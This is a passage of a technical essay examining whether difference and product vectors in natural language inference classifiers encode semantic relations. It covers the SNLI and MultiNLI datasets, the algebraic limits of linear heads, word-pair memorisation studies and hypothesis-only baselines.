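# Testing whether the components of text-pair classifiers encode the semantic relations they are assumed to encode

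## What are difference and product vectors, and what are they assumed to encode?

A text-pair classifier is a model that takes two texts and outputs a label for how they relate, such as whether the second follows from the first or whether the two contradict each other. Many neural text-pair classifiers turn each text into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and then compare the two vectors. Two very common ways to compare them are subtracting one from the other number by number, which gives the difference vector, and multiplying them number by number, which gives the product vector. The last layers of the classifier use these results, usually together with the original vectors, to compute the label.

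Adding these features often makes a classifier more accurate. The classifiers' designers have tended to make a stronger claim, that the features capture semantic relations such as contradiction. This claim is about what a trained network has learned, so it needs evidence beyond improved accuracy.

### Natural language inference and its datasets

Most of the evidence comes from one task, natural language inference (NLI), in which the model reads two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, explained the labels to their annotators with a photo caption, "Two dogs are running through a field." Given that caption, "There are animals outdoors" is definitely true of the photo, so the label is entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, so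 the label is neutral. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is definitely false, so the label is contradiction.

The third pair is a contradiction only if both sentences describe the same photo, since two dogs can run through a field while other pets sit on a couch. Bowman and colleagues adopted that assumption on purpose. Their example is a pair of sentences, one about a boat that sank in the Pacific and one about a boat that sank in the Atlantic, which could describe one event or two. If annotators never assume a shared event, only universal statements can contradict each other, but if they always assume one, a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment contradicts a sentence about somebody's lunch. Tying both sentences to one scene avoids most of these problems. It also means that a feature that "encodes contradiction" in this data would encode something narrower than logical inconsistency,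 roughly that two descriptions cannot both fit one scene.

The resulting dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), has 570,152 pairs. About 2,500 crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses, one for each label per caption. Four more people labeled each pair in a tenth of the dataset. At least three of the five annotators agreed on 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed on 58%. Agreement was lowest for the neutral label.

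*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) used much the same procedure to build MultiNLI, a set of 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government documents and fiction. Only five of the genres appear in the training data, so researchers can test a model on both familiar ("matched") and unfamiliar ("mismatched") kinds of text. MultiNLI is harder than SNLI. A type of model that labelled 86.7% of SNLI's test pairs correctly scored 72.2% on MultiNLI. Researchers still use both datasets with newer models, and *Lost in Inference* (2024) used them to evaluate large language models.

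### From two texts to a label

The difference and product vectors belong to one design, the bi-encoder, which encodes the two texts separately and then compares them. *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data* (Conneau, Kiela and colleagues, 2017) gives the clearest account of it, for a model known as InferSent. An encoder turns the premise into a vector u, and the same encoder turns the hypothesis into a vector v. The model then joins u, v, the difference vector |u−v| (the absolute difference at each position) and the product vector u∗v (the product at each position) into one vector, and passes it to the classification head. The head is a small network with one hidden layer of 512 units that outputs a probability for each label. In the best version, u and v had 4,096 numbers each, so the head received 16,384.

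A cross-encoder reads both texts as one sequence. Words in the premise can affect the processing of words in the hypothesis from the first layer on, and there are no separate vectors u and v to subtract. Cross-encoders tend to be more accurate than bi-encoders but much slower. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) calculated how long it takes to find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences with BERT, a pretrained language model. A cross-encoder must run once for each of the almost 50 million pairs, which takes about 65 hours on one graphics processor. A bi-encoder encodes each sentence once, which takes about five seconds in total, and the comparisons take a hundredth of a second.

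*Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (2025) describes a model that encodes the premise and hypothesis together, with a separator token between them. The model multiplies the vectors of the opening token and the separator to make its initial label prediction. But each vector depends on both texts, so multiplying them does not compare a premise vector with a hypothesis vector.

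A prompted language model doesn't need a head of this kind either, because it writes its label as a word. In *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference* (2026), the model receives a prompt containing the text and the hypothesis, and answers "Entailment", "Neutral" or "Contradiction" with an explanation.

### The features, and where each model computes them

In full, the input to the head of a typical bi-encoder is

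[u; v; u−v; u∗v]

where the semicolons mean "placed end to end". Take vectors of only two numbers, u = (0.9, 0.2) and v = (0.8, −0.7). Then u−v = (0.1, 0.9) and u∗v = (0.72, −0.14), and the head receives eight numbers: (0.9, 0.2, 0.8, −0.7, 0.1, 0.9, 0.72, −0.14). In the first dimension the two texts nearly agree, which gives a small difference and a large positive product. In the second they have opposite signs, so the difference is large and the product negative.

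The entries of u∗v sum to 0.58, the dot product, and dividing that by the product of the vectors' lengths gives cosine similarity. The squared entries of u−v sum to 0.82, the squared distance between the two points. So the comparison features contain the per-dimension values used to compute two familiar measures of similarity. Because these values have not been summed, the head can weight each dimension separately, and differently for each label.

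If the head is a single layer, its weights form a table with one row per label and, in this example, eight columns. The fifth and sixth columns apply to u−v, and these weights and their inputs make up the u−v block. Each label's score is the sum of the four blocks' contributions plus a constant. Many models use |u−v| instead of u−v. The two are equal in this example, but swapping the texts would change u−v to (−0.1, −0.9) and leave |u−v| and u∗v unchanged.

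Models also differ in what they compare. Mou, Men and colleagues (2015) compare whole sentences in *Natural Language Inference by Tree-Based Convolution and Heuristic Matching*. Their encoder slides small pattern detectors over a sentence's grammatical tree and condenses the result into one vector of 300 numbers. Sentence-BERT also produces one vector per sentence, by default the average of BERT's output vectors. During training, its single-layer head takes (u, v, |u−v|), without the product. Reimers and Gurevych then discard the head and compare sentences by the cosine similarity of u and v.

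Chen, Ling and colleagues (2016), in *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference*, compare words. Their model, ESIM, first runs a recurrent network over each text in both directions, which gives a vector aᵢ for each premise word in its context and bⱼ for each hypothesis word. It then looks for the counterpart of each word in the other text. The score for a pair of words is the dot product of their vectors,

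eᵢⱼ = aᵢ · bⱼ

and the counterpart of premise word i is an average of all the hypothesis words, weighted by these scores:

ãᵢ = Σⱼ [exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)] bⱼ

Suppose a premise word has the vector (1, 1) and the hypothesis has two words, (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The scores are 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the counterpart is (1.38, 0.38). This alignment is soft because the counterpart combines both hypothesis words, with most of the weight on the first. ESIM then forms [aᵢ; ãᵢ; aᵢ−ãᵢ; aᵢ∗ãᵢ], where the difference is (−0.38, 0.62) and the product is (1.38, 0.38). It does the same for each hypothesis word, aligning it with the premise.

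A second recurrent network processes these word-level comparisons in order. The model then takes averages and maxima over the words before the head computes a label. These two steps mix the difference with everything else, so the head has no separate block for it. ESIM is also not strictly a bi-encoder, since it encodes the texts separately but combines information from both before it has a vector for either.

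A year later, an overlapping team built a true bi-encoder for a competition that required a single vector per sentence. In *Recurrent Neural Network-Based Sentence Encoder with Gated Attention for Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2017) moved the difference and product features to whole-sentence vectors and took the absolute value of the difference.

| Model | What it compares | Difference | Product |
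|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-based model, Mou and colleagues | whole sentences | signed | yes |
| ESIM, Chen and colleagues | each word and its soft-aligned counterpart | signed | yes |
| InferSent, Conneau and colleagues | whole sentences | absolute | yes |
| 2017 bi-encoder, Chen and colleagues | whole sentences | absolute | yes |
| Sentence-BERT, Reimers and Gurevych | whole sentences | absolute | no |

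A result about one row may not hold for another. For example, we would learn little about |u−v| in Sentence-BERT from evidence that ESIM's word-level differences respond to opposites like "running" and "sitting".

### What the designers said the features do

The idea that one part of the network should encode the relation predates fixed difference and product operations. In *Recursive Neural Networks Can Learn Logical Semantics*, Bowman, Potts and Manning (2014) put a comparison layer with learned weights between the two encoders and the classifier. They stated the layer's purpose, writing that it was "meant to" produce features capturing the relation between two phrases. Conneau and colleagues likewise introduced their matching operations as a way to "extract relations between u and v".

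Mou and colleagues describe the product and the difference as measures of "similarity" or "closeness". They also compare the difference to offsets between word vectors, where the step from "man" to "king" is roughly the step from "woman" to "queen", so that a difference between vectors can stand for a relation between words. They conclude that "vector offset is useful in capturing generic sentence relationships", much as in these analogies. Accuracy rose when they included the difference, which supports the claim that it is useful. But for the analogy to hold, pairs with the same label would need to have similar offsets, which accuracy does not measure. Mou and colleagues also point out that a linear layer could compute the same difference from u and v alone, so they attribute the gain to easier training.

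Their table of examples also contains unexpected labels. For the premise "Two men on bicycles competing in a race", it labels "Men are riding bicycles on the streets" a contradiction and "A few people are catching fish" neutral, which they gloss as "irrelevant". Given the instructions SNLI's annotators received, one would expect the reverse. It helps to define contradiction before testing whether a vector encodes it.

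In the best-known statement of what these vectors are assumed to encode, Chen and colleagues write that they "expect" the difference and product in ESIM to sharpen the local comparison and to "capture inference relationships such as contradiction". In the relevant experiment, removing both together lowered overall accuracy by one percentage point. This result does not show how much each feature contributed or whether the additional errors were on contradictions. The 2017 paper on the bi-encoder uses the same two operations without repeating the expectation.

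Reimers and Gurevych say that |u−v| measures the distance between the dimensions of the two vectors, which is true by definition, and that it thereby ensures that similar pairs end up closer together and dissimilar pairs further apart. The second claim is about training, and they support it by comparing heads with different features, among which they found |u−v| the most important. But they made that comparison by removing the head after training and measuring how well the cosine similarity of u and v matched human ratings of similarity. The finding therefore concerns the encoder that the head helped to train, and does not show whether |u−v| encoded entailment or contradiction while the head was in place.

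### Where such heads survive

Translation evaluation is probably the most prominent use of difference and product vectors. *COMET* (2020) introduced a model that scores a machine translation against the source text and a human reference. Its head receives the absolute difference and the product of the translation's vector with each of the other two. According to the paper, the strength of these features lies in "highlighting the differences between embeddings in the semantic feature space". *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) still used the default COMET model. In *COMET-poly*, Züfle, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) extended the design with a further difference and product for each alternative translation added to the input.

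In software testing, *SemLink* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a web page still matches the link pointing to it. It computes a "semantic difference vector" from Sentence-BERT encodings and feeds it to a small network. This design was chosen for speed, and the system ran about 47.5 times faster than GPT-5.2 while coming within 2.3% of its recall. The assumption about what such vectors encode has survived along with the architecture, and is reflected in the vector's name. However, COMET predicts quality and SemLink predicts a match, rather than NLI labels, so any relation their features hold need not be entailment or contradiction.

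Elsewhere, other methods have replaced difference and product vectors. For NLI, one can use a cross-encoder or prompt a language model. In translation evaluation, Garland and Berger (*Pterodactyl*, 2026) report that language models prompted as judges are increasingly used, and they keep two learned metrics from 2022 and 2023 as baselines for their own prompted system. Training sentence encoders no longer requires a classification head. *One Sentence, Two Embeddings* (2025) uses inference pairs in a contrastive loss, which moves a premise's vector towards those of hypotheses it entails and away from those of hypotheses it contradicts.

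### Helpful, decodable, used

*Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019), a case study of InferSent, distinguishes what a sentence vector could represent from what it does represent after training, which depends largely on the training data. The same distinction applies to difference and product vectors. The claim that a trained component "captures" contradiction can mean any of three things, and each needs a different experiment.

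The component may be *helpful*, meaning that accuracy falls without it. Researchers test this with an ablation, in which they remove or overwrite the component and measure what changes. Ideally, they train the classifier several times with the component and several times without it, because results vary with the random starting point. An ablation can show that the component matters for accuracy, but not why.

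The relation may be *decodable* from the component, meaning that one can predict it from the component's values. This is tested with a probe, a small classifier trained on the frozen vectors and tested on new pairs. In *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026), logistic regression on [u; v; |u−v|] from a frozen embedding model labelled 71% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, where guessing would get about a third. The figure fell to 53% after the embedding model was further trained to treat any omitted fact as a change. But the regression used all three blocks at once, so the result doesn't show whether the label can be predicted from |u−v| alone. The regression may also have relied on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in a dataset without being the relation. The standard example is a negation word in the hypothesis.

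Finally, the classifier may have *used* the relation, meaning that changing the relation in the component changes the output as the relation requires. Showing this requires an intervention. One could replace the difference vector of an entailed pair with that of a contradictory pair and see whether the label changes to contradiction. A change of label is not enough by itself, because the swap may also have carried over a shortcut cue or damaged the input so badly that the new label is arbitrary. The experiment has to vary the relation while holding such cues fixed.

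One of these claims can be true while another is false. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that every weight in the u−v block is zero. A probe might still decode contradiction from u−v, but changing u−v alone could not alter the label. Or a classifier might rely heavily on its u−v block, while another trained from scratch without the block learns to compute the same thing from u and v and scores just as well. The first classifier then uses the relation, but the component is not helpful as measured by accuracy after retraining.

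## What relations can these vectors represent in principle?

We can use algebra to answer some questions about difference and product vectors without training a classifier. If no choice of weights lets a classifier's head identify a relation from a feature, training cannot produce a head that does. The answer depends on the head as well as the feature, because a linear head, which has a single layer, can do much less with the same vectors than a head with a nonlinear hidden layer.

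Linear heads are common. Sentence-BERT has one, and InferSent's head is equivalent to one. Sileo, Van De Cruys and colleagues (2019) point out in *Composition of Sentence Embeddings* that InferSent's hidden layer applies no nonlinear function, and two linear layers in a row are equivalent to a single linear layer.

### The signed difference is redundant

Suppose a linear layer multiplies the signed difference u−v by a weight matrix W. Then

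W(u−v) = Wu − Wv = [W, −W][u; v]

The right-hand side is a linear layer on the concatenation [u; v], with weights W for u and −W for v, so anything the layer can compute from u−v, it can also compute from u and v. Mou and colleagues give this identity for their tree-based model. It applies to deeper heads too, because they also start with a linear layer.

The reverse does not hold, since u−v loses information. For example, the vectors (0.9, 0.2) and (0.8, −0.7) have the same difference, (0.1, 0.9), as the vectors (0.1, 0.9) and (0, 0).

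A redundant feature such as u−v can still make training easier, but it also makes the weights harder to interpret, because one can move weight from the u−v block to the u and v blocks without changing any score. The features |u−v| and u∗v are not redundant in this way. They are not weighted sums of the entries of u and v, so they let a linear head compute scores that it could not compute from u and v alone.

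### Which text entails which?

Sileo and colleagues give the example of "It just rained" and "The ground is wet", where the first entails the second but not the other way round. Since |u−v| and u∗v are the same in either order, a head that receives only these two vectors must give both orders the same label, however many layers it has.

Including u and v makes the order visible, but only in a limited way. In the head that Reimers and Gurevych used to train Sentence-BERT, the score for one label has the form

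s(u, v) = a·u + b·v + c·|u−v| + k

where a, b and c are the weights of the three blocks and k is a constant. Swapping the texts exchanges u and v in the first two terms and leaves the rest alone, so

s(u, v) − s(v, u) = (a−b)·(u−v) = (a−b)·u − (a−b)·v

The |u−v| block cancels out, as would a product block, leaving the difference between two numbers that each depend on only one text. In effect, the head ranks all texts on a single scale, and this ranking determines which order of a pair gets the higher entailment score.

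This is less of a problem for entailment than it may seem. If one text entails another and the two are not equivalent, the first is more specific, so a ranking from specific to general can reflect the relation. The ranking could put "Two dogs are running through a field" above "There are animals outdoors", while |u−v| indicates that the two are about similar things. However, a ranking cannot represent a relation that runs in a circle. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, so no ranking can place each of them above the one it beats.

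The signed difference has the opposite problem. If a linear head receives only u−v, with weights w, then

s(u, v) + s(v, u) = w·(u−v) + k + w·(v−u) + k = 2k

The scores for the two orders of a pair add up to the same number for every pair of texts. But contradiction is symmetric, since two captions that cannot describe the same scene contradict each other in either order. A good contradiction score would be high in both orders for contradictory pairs and low in both orders for all others, which a constant sum rules out. So a linear head cannot pick out contradiction from u−v alone. If it also receives other features, any part of the contradiction score that stays the same when the texts are swapped has to come from those features.

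### Scores that never compare the two texts

A linear score on u−v has a further limitation. It can be written as

s(u, v) = w·(u−v) + k = g(u) − g(v) + k

where g(x) = w·x. For the concatenation [u; v], the score is g(u) + h(v) + k, with a separate function for each position. Either way, the head scores each text on its own and adds up the results.

Single words make the consequence easy to see. Suppose a classifier should say whether the second word is a hypernym of the first, meaning a term for a broader category, as "animal" is for "dog". Then

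s(dog, animal) + s(apple, fruit) = s(dog, fruit) + s(apple, animal)

because each side contains the same four single-word scores and twice the constant. Say that a score above zero means "yes". If both true pairs on the left score above zero, their sum is positive, so at least one of the false pairs on the right must also score above zero. Better vectors would not help, and neither would more training. The derivation assumes only that each vector depends on one text.

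With three labels, the argument applies to the difference between two labels' scores, which is also a sum of single-text scores. If entailment scores higher than neutral for two pairs, it must also score higher than neutral for at least one of the two pairs formed by exchanging their hypotheses. That pair could still be labelled a contradiction, but the two new pairs cannot both be labelled neutral.

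A product term removes this limitation. Take vectors of three numbers, which stand for "concerns animals", "concerns food" and "is a general term":

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0, 0) |
| animal | (1, 0, 1) |
| apple | (0, 1, 0) |
| fruit | (0, 1, 1) |

Now let the score be u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + v₃ − u₃ − 1.5. The products raise the score when the words share a topic, and the single-word terms raise it when the second word is more general. The two true pairs each score 0.5, (dog, fruit) and (apple, animal) each score −0.5, and the reversed pair (animal, dog) scores −1.5.

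Absolute differences also work. The score v₃ − u₃ − |u₁−v₁| − |u₂−v₂| − 0.5 accepts the same two pairs and rejects the other three. A nonlinear hidden layer can compute the absolute value from the signed difference, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) and each term is a standard hidden unit. With a large enough hidden layer, a head could therefore work without precomputed comparison features.

The product u∗v only multiplies each dimension of one vector by the same dimension of the other. Sileo and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary space in which the first dimension is high if it just rained and the second is high if the ground is wet. If the two sentences have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), their product is (0, 0), which doesn't capture the connection between them. A term that crosses dimensions, u₁v₂ − u₂v₁, equals 1 when the rain sentence comes first and −1 when the order is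 reversed. Sileo and colleagues took this idea from models that predict missing facts in databases, such as which country a city is in. The simpler of these models, DistMult, scores a relation by a weighted sum of products, as a linear head on u∗v does, so neither can tell which direction a relation runs.

However, an encoder trained together with the head could avoid the problem. It could give "It just rained" the vector (1, 1), since rain wets the ground, and leave "The ground is wet" at (0, 1). The product would then be (0, 1), and the first dimension would show the direction.

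Sileo and colleagues tested whether richer features help in practice. They trained InferSent-style models on about a million NLI pairs with six sets of features and averaged six runs of each. The usual features gave 84.2% accuracy, and the alternatives gave between 84.2% and 84.8%. The best set had no cross-dimension terms and replaced |u−v| with |v−u+t|, where t is a learned vector that makes the feature depend on the order of the texts. Either the encoders had already learned to work around the limits of the usual features, or few examples in the benchmark required them to. Sileo and colleagues suggest that richer features might matter more on datasets with more asymmetric relations.

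### Do classifiers of word pairs learn a relation?

The best-known test of the missing comparison uses word pairs. In *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) examined classifiers that decide whether one word, x, entails another, y. The classifiers received either the two words' vectors concatenated or the signed difference y−x. Levy and colleagues built nine kinds of vectors from the contexts in which each word occurs in Wikipedia, and tried them with logistic regression and with linear and quadratic support vector machines (SVMs).

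They used five datasets. BLESS and the Baroni dataset cover hypernyms, and the Kotlerman dataset consists of nouns that occur in similar contexts. The Turney dataset covers many relations, including those between objects and their parts or qualities. The Levy dataset comes from medical propositions.

Levy and colleagues were first concerned with lexical memorisation, in which a classifier learns that a particular word in a particular position predicts the label. If pairs with "animal" as the second word are usually positive, a classifier can learn to accept all of them. To measure this, the researchers trained classifiers that received only the identity of the second word. On BLESS, with an ordinary random split into training and test pairs, these classifiers achieved an F1 score of 0.960. (F1 combines precision, the share of accepted pairs that are correct, with recall, the share of correct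 pairs that are accepted.) Adding the context vectors did not improve F1 on BLESS, but raised it by 7 to 16 points on the other four datasets.

Levy and colleagues then switched to a lexical split, which divides the vocabulary so that no test word appears in training. They had to discard every pair with one word on each side of the split, which was about half of each dataset. The table gives F1 scores under this split.

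| Dataset | Pairs before the split | Best trained classifier | Second word's vector only | Cosine similarity, no trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlerman | 2,940 | 0.408 | 0.375 | 0.461 |
| BLESS | 14,547 | 0.665 | 0.637 | 0.197 |
| Baroni | 2,770 | 0.774 | 0.663 | 0.788 |
| Turney | 1,692 | 0.696 | 0.649 | 0.642 |
| Levy | 12,602 | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.231 |

On four of the five datasets, a classifier given only the second word came within five points of the best one. On two datasets, plain cosine similarity with a tuned threshold beat every trained classifier, even though it gives "dog entails animal" and "animal entails dog" the same score.

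These baselines suggest that the classifiers made little use of the first word. A more direct test used mismatched pairs. Levy and colleagues took the first and second words of the true test pairs and recombined them into pairs that were probably false, such as (banana, animal). A classifier that had learned the relation should reject most of these. They compared recall with "match error", the share of mismatched pairs that the classifier accepted, across all datasets and configurations. The fitted line was

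match error = 0.935 × recall

A classifier that accepted 80% of the true pairs would typically accept about 75% of the mismatched ones. Levy and colleagues concluded that the classifiers had learned whether y is a "prototypical hypernym" (a word that tends to name a category) and, to a lesser extent, whether x tends to name an instance.

They explained this with an argument about SVMs, which score a new pair by comparing it with training pairs. For a new pair (x, y) and a training pair (x′, y′), a linear SVM on the concatenation computes

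x·x′ + y·y′

and a linear SVM on the difference computes

x·x′ + y·y′ − x·y′ − y·x′

Neither expression contains x·y, the similarity between the two words of the new pair, so this classifier also has the additivity problem.

Polynomial SVMs, which Levy and colleagues say have the same flaw, can in principle represent a relation between the two words. A quadratic SVM on the concatenation squares the first expression, which produces the term 2(x·x′)(y·y′). This term multiplies entries of x by entries of y, so the classifier could learn to compare the words. Since the experiments included quadratic SVMs, limited capacity probably does not fully explain the high match error. The classifiers may have been able to fit the training data well with little comparison of the words.

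Levy and colleagues also tried two SVMs that take x·y into account: a standard nonlinear (RBF) SVM on the difference, and one with a similarity function of their own design. Match error fell to 0.618 times recall, or about 49% for a classifier with 80% recall. F1 improved much less. The better new SVM on each dataset beat the better linear one by nine points on Baroni and by two to four points on Kotlerman, BLESS and Levy, but scored half a point lower on Turney.

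They suspected that the vectors themselves might be inadequate. The phrase "animals such as cats" links "animals" and "cats" directly, but the vector for "animals" records only that "such" often follows it, and the vector for "cats" records only that "such" often comes shortly before it. Neither vector records that the two words occurred together, so a better head cannot recover that information from them.

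### Later work on memorisation

Part of the drop under a lexical split comes from having less training data. Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg (*Hypernyms under Siege*, 2016) used a split that discarded only about 30% of the pairs and kept roughly 90% of the rest for training, and performance did not fall dramatically. They suggest that classifiers learn which regions of the vector space contain typical hypernyms, so that training on "device" helps with "appliance". This is generalisation, but still about single words rather than pairs. When they added 139 mismatched pairs such as (rifle, animal) to the BLESS test data, their best classifier classified 121 of them as hypernyms.

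Roller and Erk (2016), in *Relations such as Hypernymy*, agreed that concatenation and difference give linear classifiers no interaction between the words, but found that the weights for the hypernym position mostly matched contexts like "such as" and "including" rather than memorised words. This helps explain why such classifiers are strong baselines. Appearing in "animals such as cats" is good evidence that "animal" names a category, though it doesn't establish what belongs to that category.

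There is also disagreement about how much a lexical split matters in practice. In *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*, Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016) report that the best classifier using only word vectors had an F1 of 0.746 with a random split and 0.637 with a lexical one. But the F1 of a model based on the phrases connecting two words also fell, from 0.761 to 0.660, which they attribute to over-generalisation rather than memorisation. The lexical split also left less than half as many training pairs. They argue that real applications usually involve at least one familiar word, and that knowing how often it is a hypernym is then legitimately useful. I would add, with support from their own procedure, that anyone who wants to measure the relation itself must also keep the words used for tuning separate, or the tuning will reward memorisation.

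### The case for difference vectors

In *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015) obtained much better results with difference vectors. They collected 12,458 word pairs covering 15 relations, including hypernyms, past tenses and collective nouns. A linear SVM classified the difference vectors for nine of these relations with an average F1 of 0.97.

In this "closed-world" test, every pair belonged to one of the nine relations. The classifier did not need to check whether two words belonged together. It could often succeed by recognising what kinds of words they were, which additivity does not prevent. For example, if one word is a past-tense verb and the other is its present tense, the past-tense relation is the obvious choice.

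Vylomova and colleagues then made the test "open-world" by adding as many random word pairs as real ones, and trained a separate nonlinear SVM for each relation. For the part–whole relation, recall was 0.96 but precision was only 0.13. The past-tense classifier accepted (turn, took), although "took" is the past tense of a different verb. Precision was much higher for hypernyms, at 0.95.

The remedy was to train on two kinds of false pairs. "Opposite" pairs reversed the order of a true pair, and "shuffled" pairs replaced one word with another from the same relation. Precision for part–whole pairs rose to 0.95, while recall fell to 0.84. The nonlinear SVM matters here because a linear one on the same differences would give each pair an additive score, which cannot reject all the shuffled pairs while accepting the true ones.

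The improvement partly survived a lexical split. As Vylomova and colleagues added more random pairs to the test data, precision fell quickly for the ordinary classifiers but only slightly for those trained with false pairs, although the latter had much lower recall. So a nonlinear classifier can use difference vectors to do more than recognise typical words, if its training data penalise that shortcut. However, they left out symmetric relations such as synonymy, so their results provide little evidence about contradiction, which is also symmetric.

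In *Why PairDiff works?*, Hakami, Bollegala and Hayashi (2017) defend the difference on theoretical grounds. They consider a general way to turn two word vectors into a relation vector, which includes every product of an entry of one with an entry of the other. Their loss is low when analogous pairs have nearby relation vectors and other pairs have distant ones. They prove that if the word vectors are standardised and their dimensions are uncorrelated, the product terms do not affect the expected loss. Dropping those terms leaves a linear combination of the two word vectors, and the difference is a special case.

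The theorem does not follow from these assumptions alone. One step of the 2017 proof sets the average product of the two words' values in a dimension to 1. Unit variance guarantees this for a word's value multiplied by itself, but not for the values of two different words. Hakami and colleagues also report experimental support, since their general operator performed best on two analogy benchmarks when it behaved like a difference. But completing an analogy is a different task from deciding whether a pair is related at all, and additive classifiers fail at the second task.

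### Adding products to word-pair classifiers

If the missing comparison is the problem, adding products should help linear classifiers most, and should help especially when the false pairs are recombined true pairs. Vu and Shwartz (2018) provide a good test in *Integrating Multiplicative Features into Supervised Distributional Methods for Lexical Entailment*, where they added either the product or the squared difference to the concatenation, difference or sum of two word vectors. The squared difference also contains a product, since (u−v)² = u² + v² − 2uv in each dimension.

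The table shows the best F1 scores, in percent, without and with these features. In the "unseen topic" test, the classifier was not trained on any pairs from the topic it was tested on. The negative examples in the ROOT09 dataset include mismatched hypernym pairs.

| Test | Dataset | Linear classifiers | Nonlinear classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | ROOT09 | 65.9 → 84.6 | 87.3 → 88.8 |
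| Random split | BLESS | 83.8 → 89.5 | 94.0 → 94.3 |
| Lexical split | ROOT09 | 66.0 → 77.9 | 76.8 → 81.6 |
| Lexical split | BLESS | 70.6 → 74.5 | 63.0 → 73.8 |
| Unseen topic | BLESS | 69.9 → 77.0 | 78.7 → 81.5 |

Linear classifiers on ROOT09 gained the most, almost 19 points, as expected from the algebra. Nonlinear classifiers gained little with a random split, presumably because they could already compare the words. They gained more in the stricter tests, so being able to compare the words did not mean they had learned a comparison that generalised.

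The products seem to have contributed mostly information about relatedness. Without them, a classifier labelled "good" an attribute of "cloak", apparently because "good" is an adjective. Adding the products led it to classify the pair correctly as random. Vu and Shwartz found that random pairs in BLESS had a mean cosine similarity of 0.14, while the means for the real relations ranged from 0.28 to 0.43. The mean for hypernyms (0.28) was close to those for events and attributes (both 0.30). Similarity therefore separates related from unrelated words much better than it separates one relation from another.

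### From word pairs to sentence pairs

The same algebra applies to sentences. A bi-encoder with a linear head on [u; v], on u−v, or on both cannot match a hypothesis to its premise, however good the encoder is. In SNLI, a premise would shift the additive scores of its three hypotheses by the same amounts, so only the hypotheses could account for their different labels.

This makes one result from Mou and colleagues puzzling. They describe a head with a single softmax layer, which is linear up to the final conversion into probabilities, and report 79.3% accuracy on SNLI with the concatenation alone. Either the hypotheses alone were highly predictive of the labels, or the model had a nonlinear layer after the concatenation that they did not describe.

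The usual sentence features already include a remedy like the one Vu and Shwartz proposed for words, so the heads of InferSent and Sentence-BERT are not additive. Sileo and colleagues found that 12 of the 25 sentence-embedding models on the SNLI leaderboard in February 2019 used u, v, |u−v| and u∗v together, and 7 more used a reduced version. Levy and colleagues showed that a classifier can score well on a relation by judging one side of the pair, and that mismatched pairs can expose this, but their result does not prove that models with these features fail to compare their texts.

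These measurements on words do not transfer directly to InferSent. The word vectors were fixed before the classifier saw any labels, whereas InferSent's encoder is trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs and can learn vectors that suit the classifier head. Whole sentences seldom recur, so a classifier that memorised would have to rely on recurring words or phrasings, and a lexical split with no words shared between the training and test sets would leave almost no sentence pairs. For words, the products mostly added information about relatedness, which is less useful for telling entailment from contradiction, because in SNLI both kinds of hypothesis are often about the same things as the premise.

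The additivity argument does not apply to ESIM, although ESIM might seem closest to the word-pair experiments because it subtracts word vectors. The soft-aligned counterpart ãᵢ already depends on both texts, so no sum of single-text scores can reproduce aᵢ−ãᵢ.

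## Can a classifier get the label right without the relation?

A classifier that can compare two texts may still learn a shortcut for predicting the label. For example, the crowdworkers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses often contradicted a caption by writing that somebody was asleep. Suppose one dimension of a sentence vector is high for "sleeping". The captions mostly describe activities, so the two texts would usually differ in this dimension when the hypothesis mentions sleep, and the matching entry of |u−v| would be large mainly for contradictions. A plot, an ablation or a probe could then make that entry look like a detector of contradiction, although it only tracks a word. Neurons that fire for shortcuts raise the same problem. It therefore makes sense to check which shortcuts the data contain, and whether the classifier's answers follow them, before looking inside the model.

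### Labels from the hypothesis alone

The simplest check is to hide the premise. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained InferSent's encoder with a classifier that received only the hypothesis. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, did the same with fastText, a simple classifier based on single words and two-word sequences. An NLI label describes a relation between two texts, so a model given only one of them should not do much better than the majority baseline, which always gives the most common label.

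| Dataset | Majority baseline | InferSent encoder, hypothesis only | fastText, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 69.0% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4% | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 55.2% | 52.3% |

A stronger encoder adds little to hypothesis-only accuracy. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) reports 70% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. That seems too low to explain the 79.3% that Mou and colleagues reported for the concatenation alone, so their classifier head probably had a nonlinear layer that they did not describe.

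Gururangan and colleagues call the cues behind these scores annotation artifacts, and trace them to the habits of people who had to write many hypotheses quickly. Entailed hypotheses often replace a specific word with a general one, such as "animal" for "dog". Neutral ones add a purpose or a modifier, and contradictions use negation or describe someone sleeping. The example in SNLI's instructions may have encouraged some of this, since its entailed hypothesis contains "animals" and "outdoors" and its neutral one ends with "to catch a stick". Length is also a clue, since the median neutral hypothesis has 9 words, while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer.

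Poliak and colleagues measured how strongly a word w gives away a label l with

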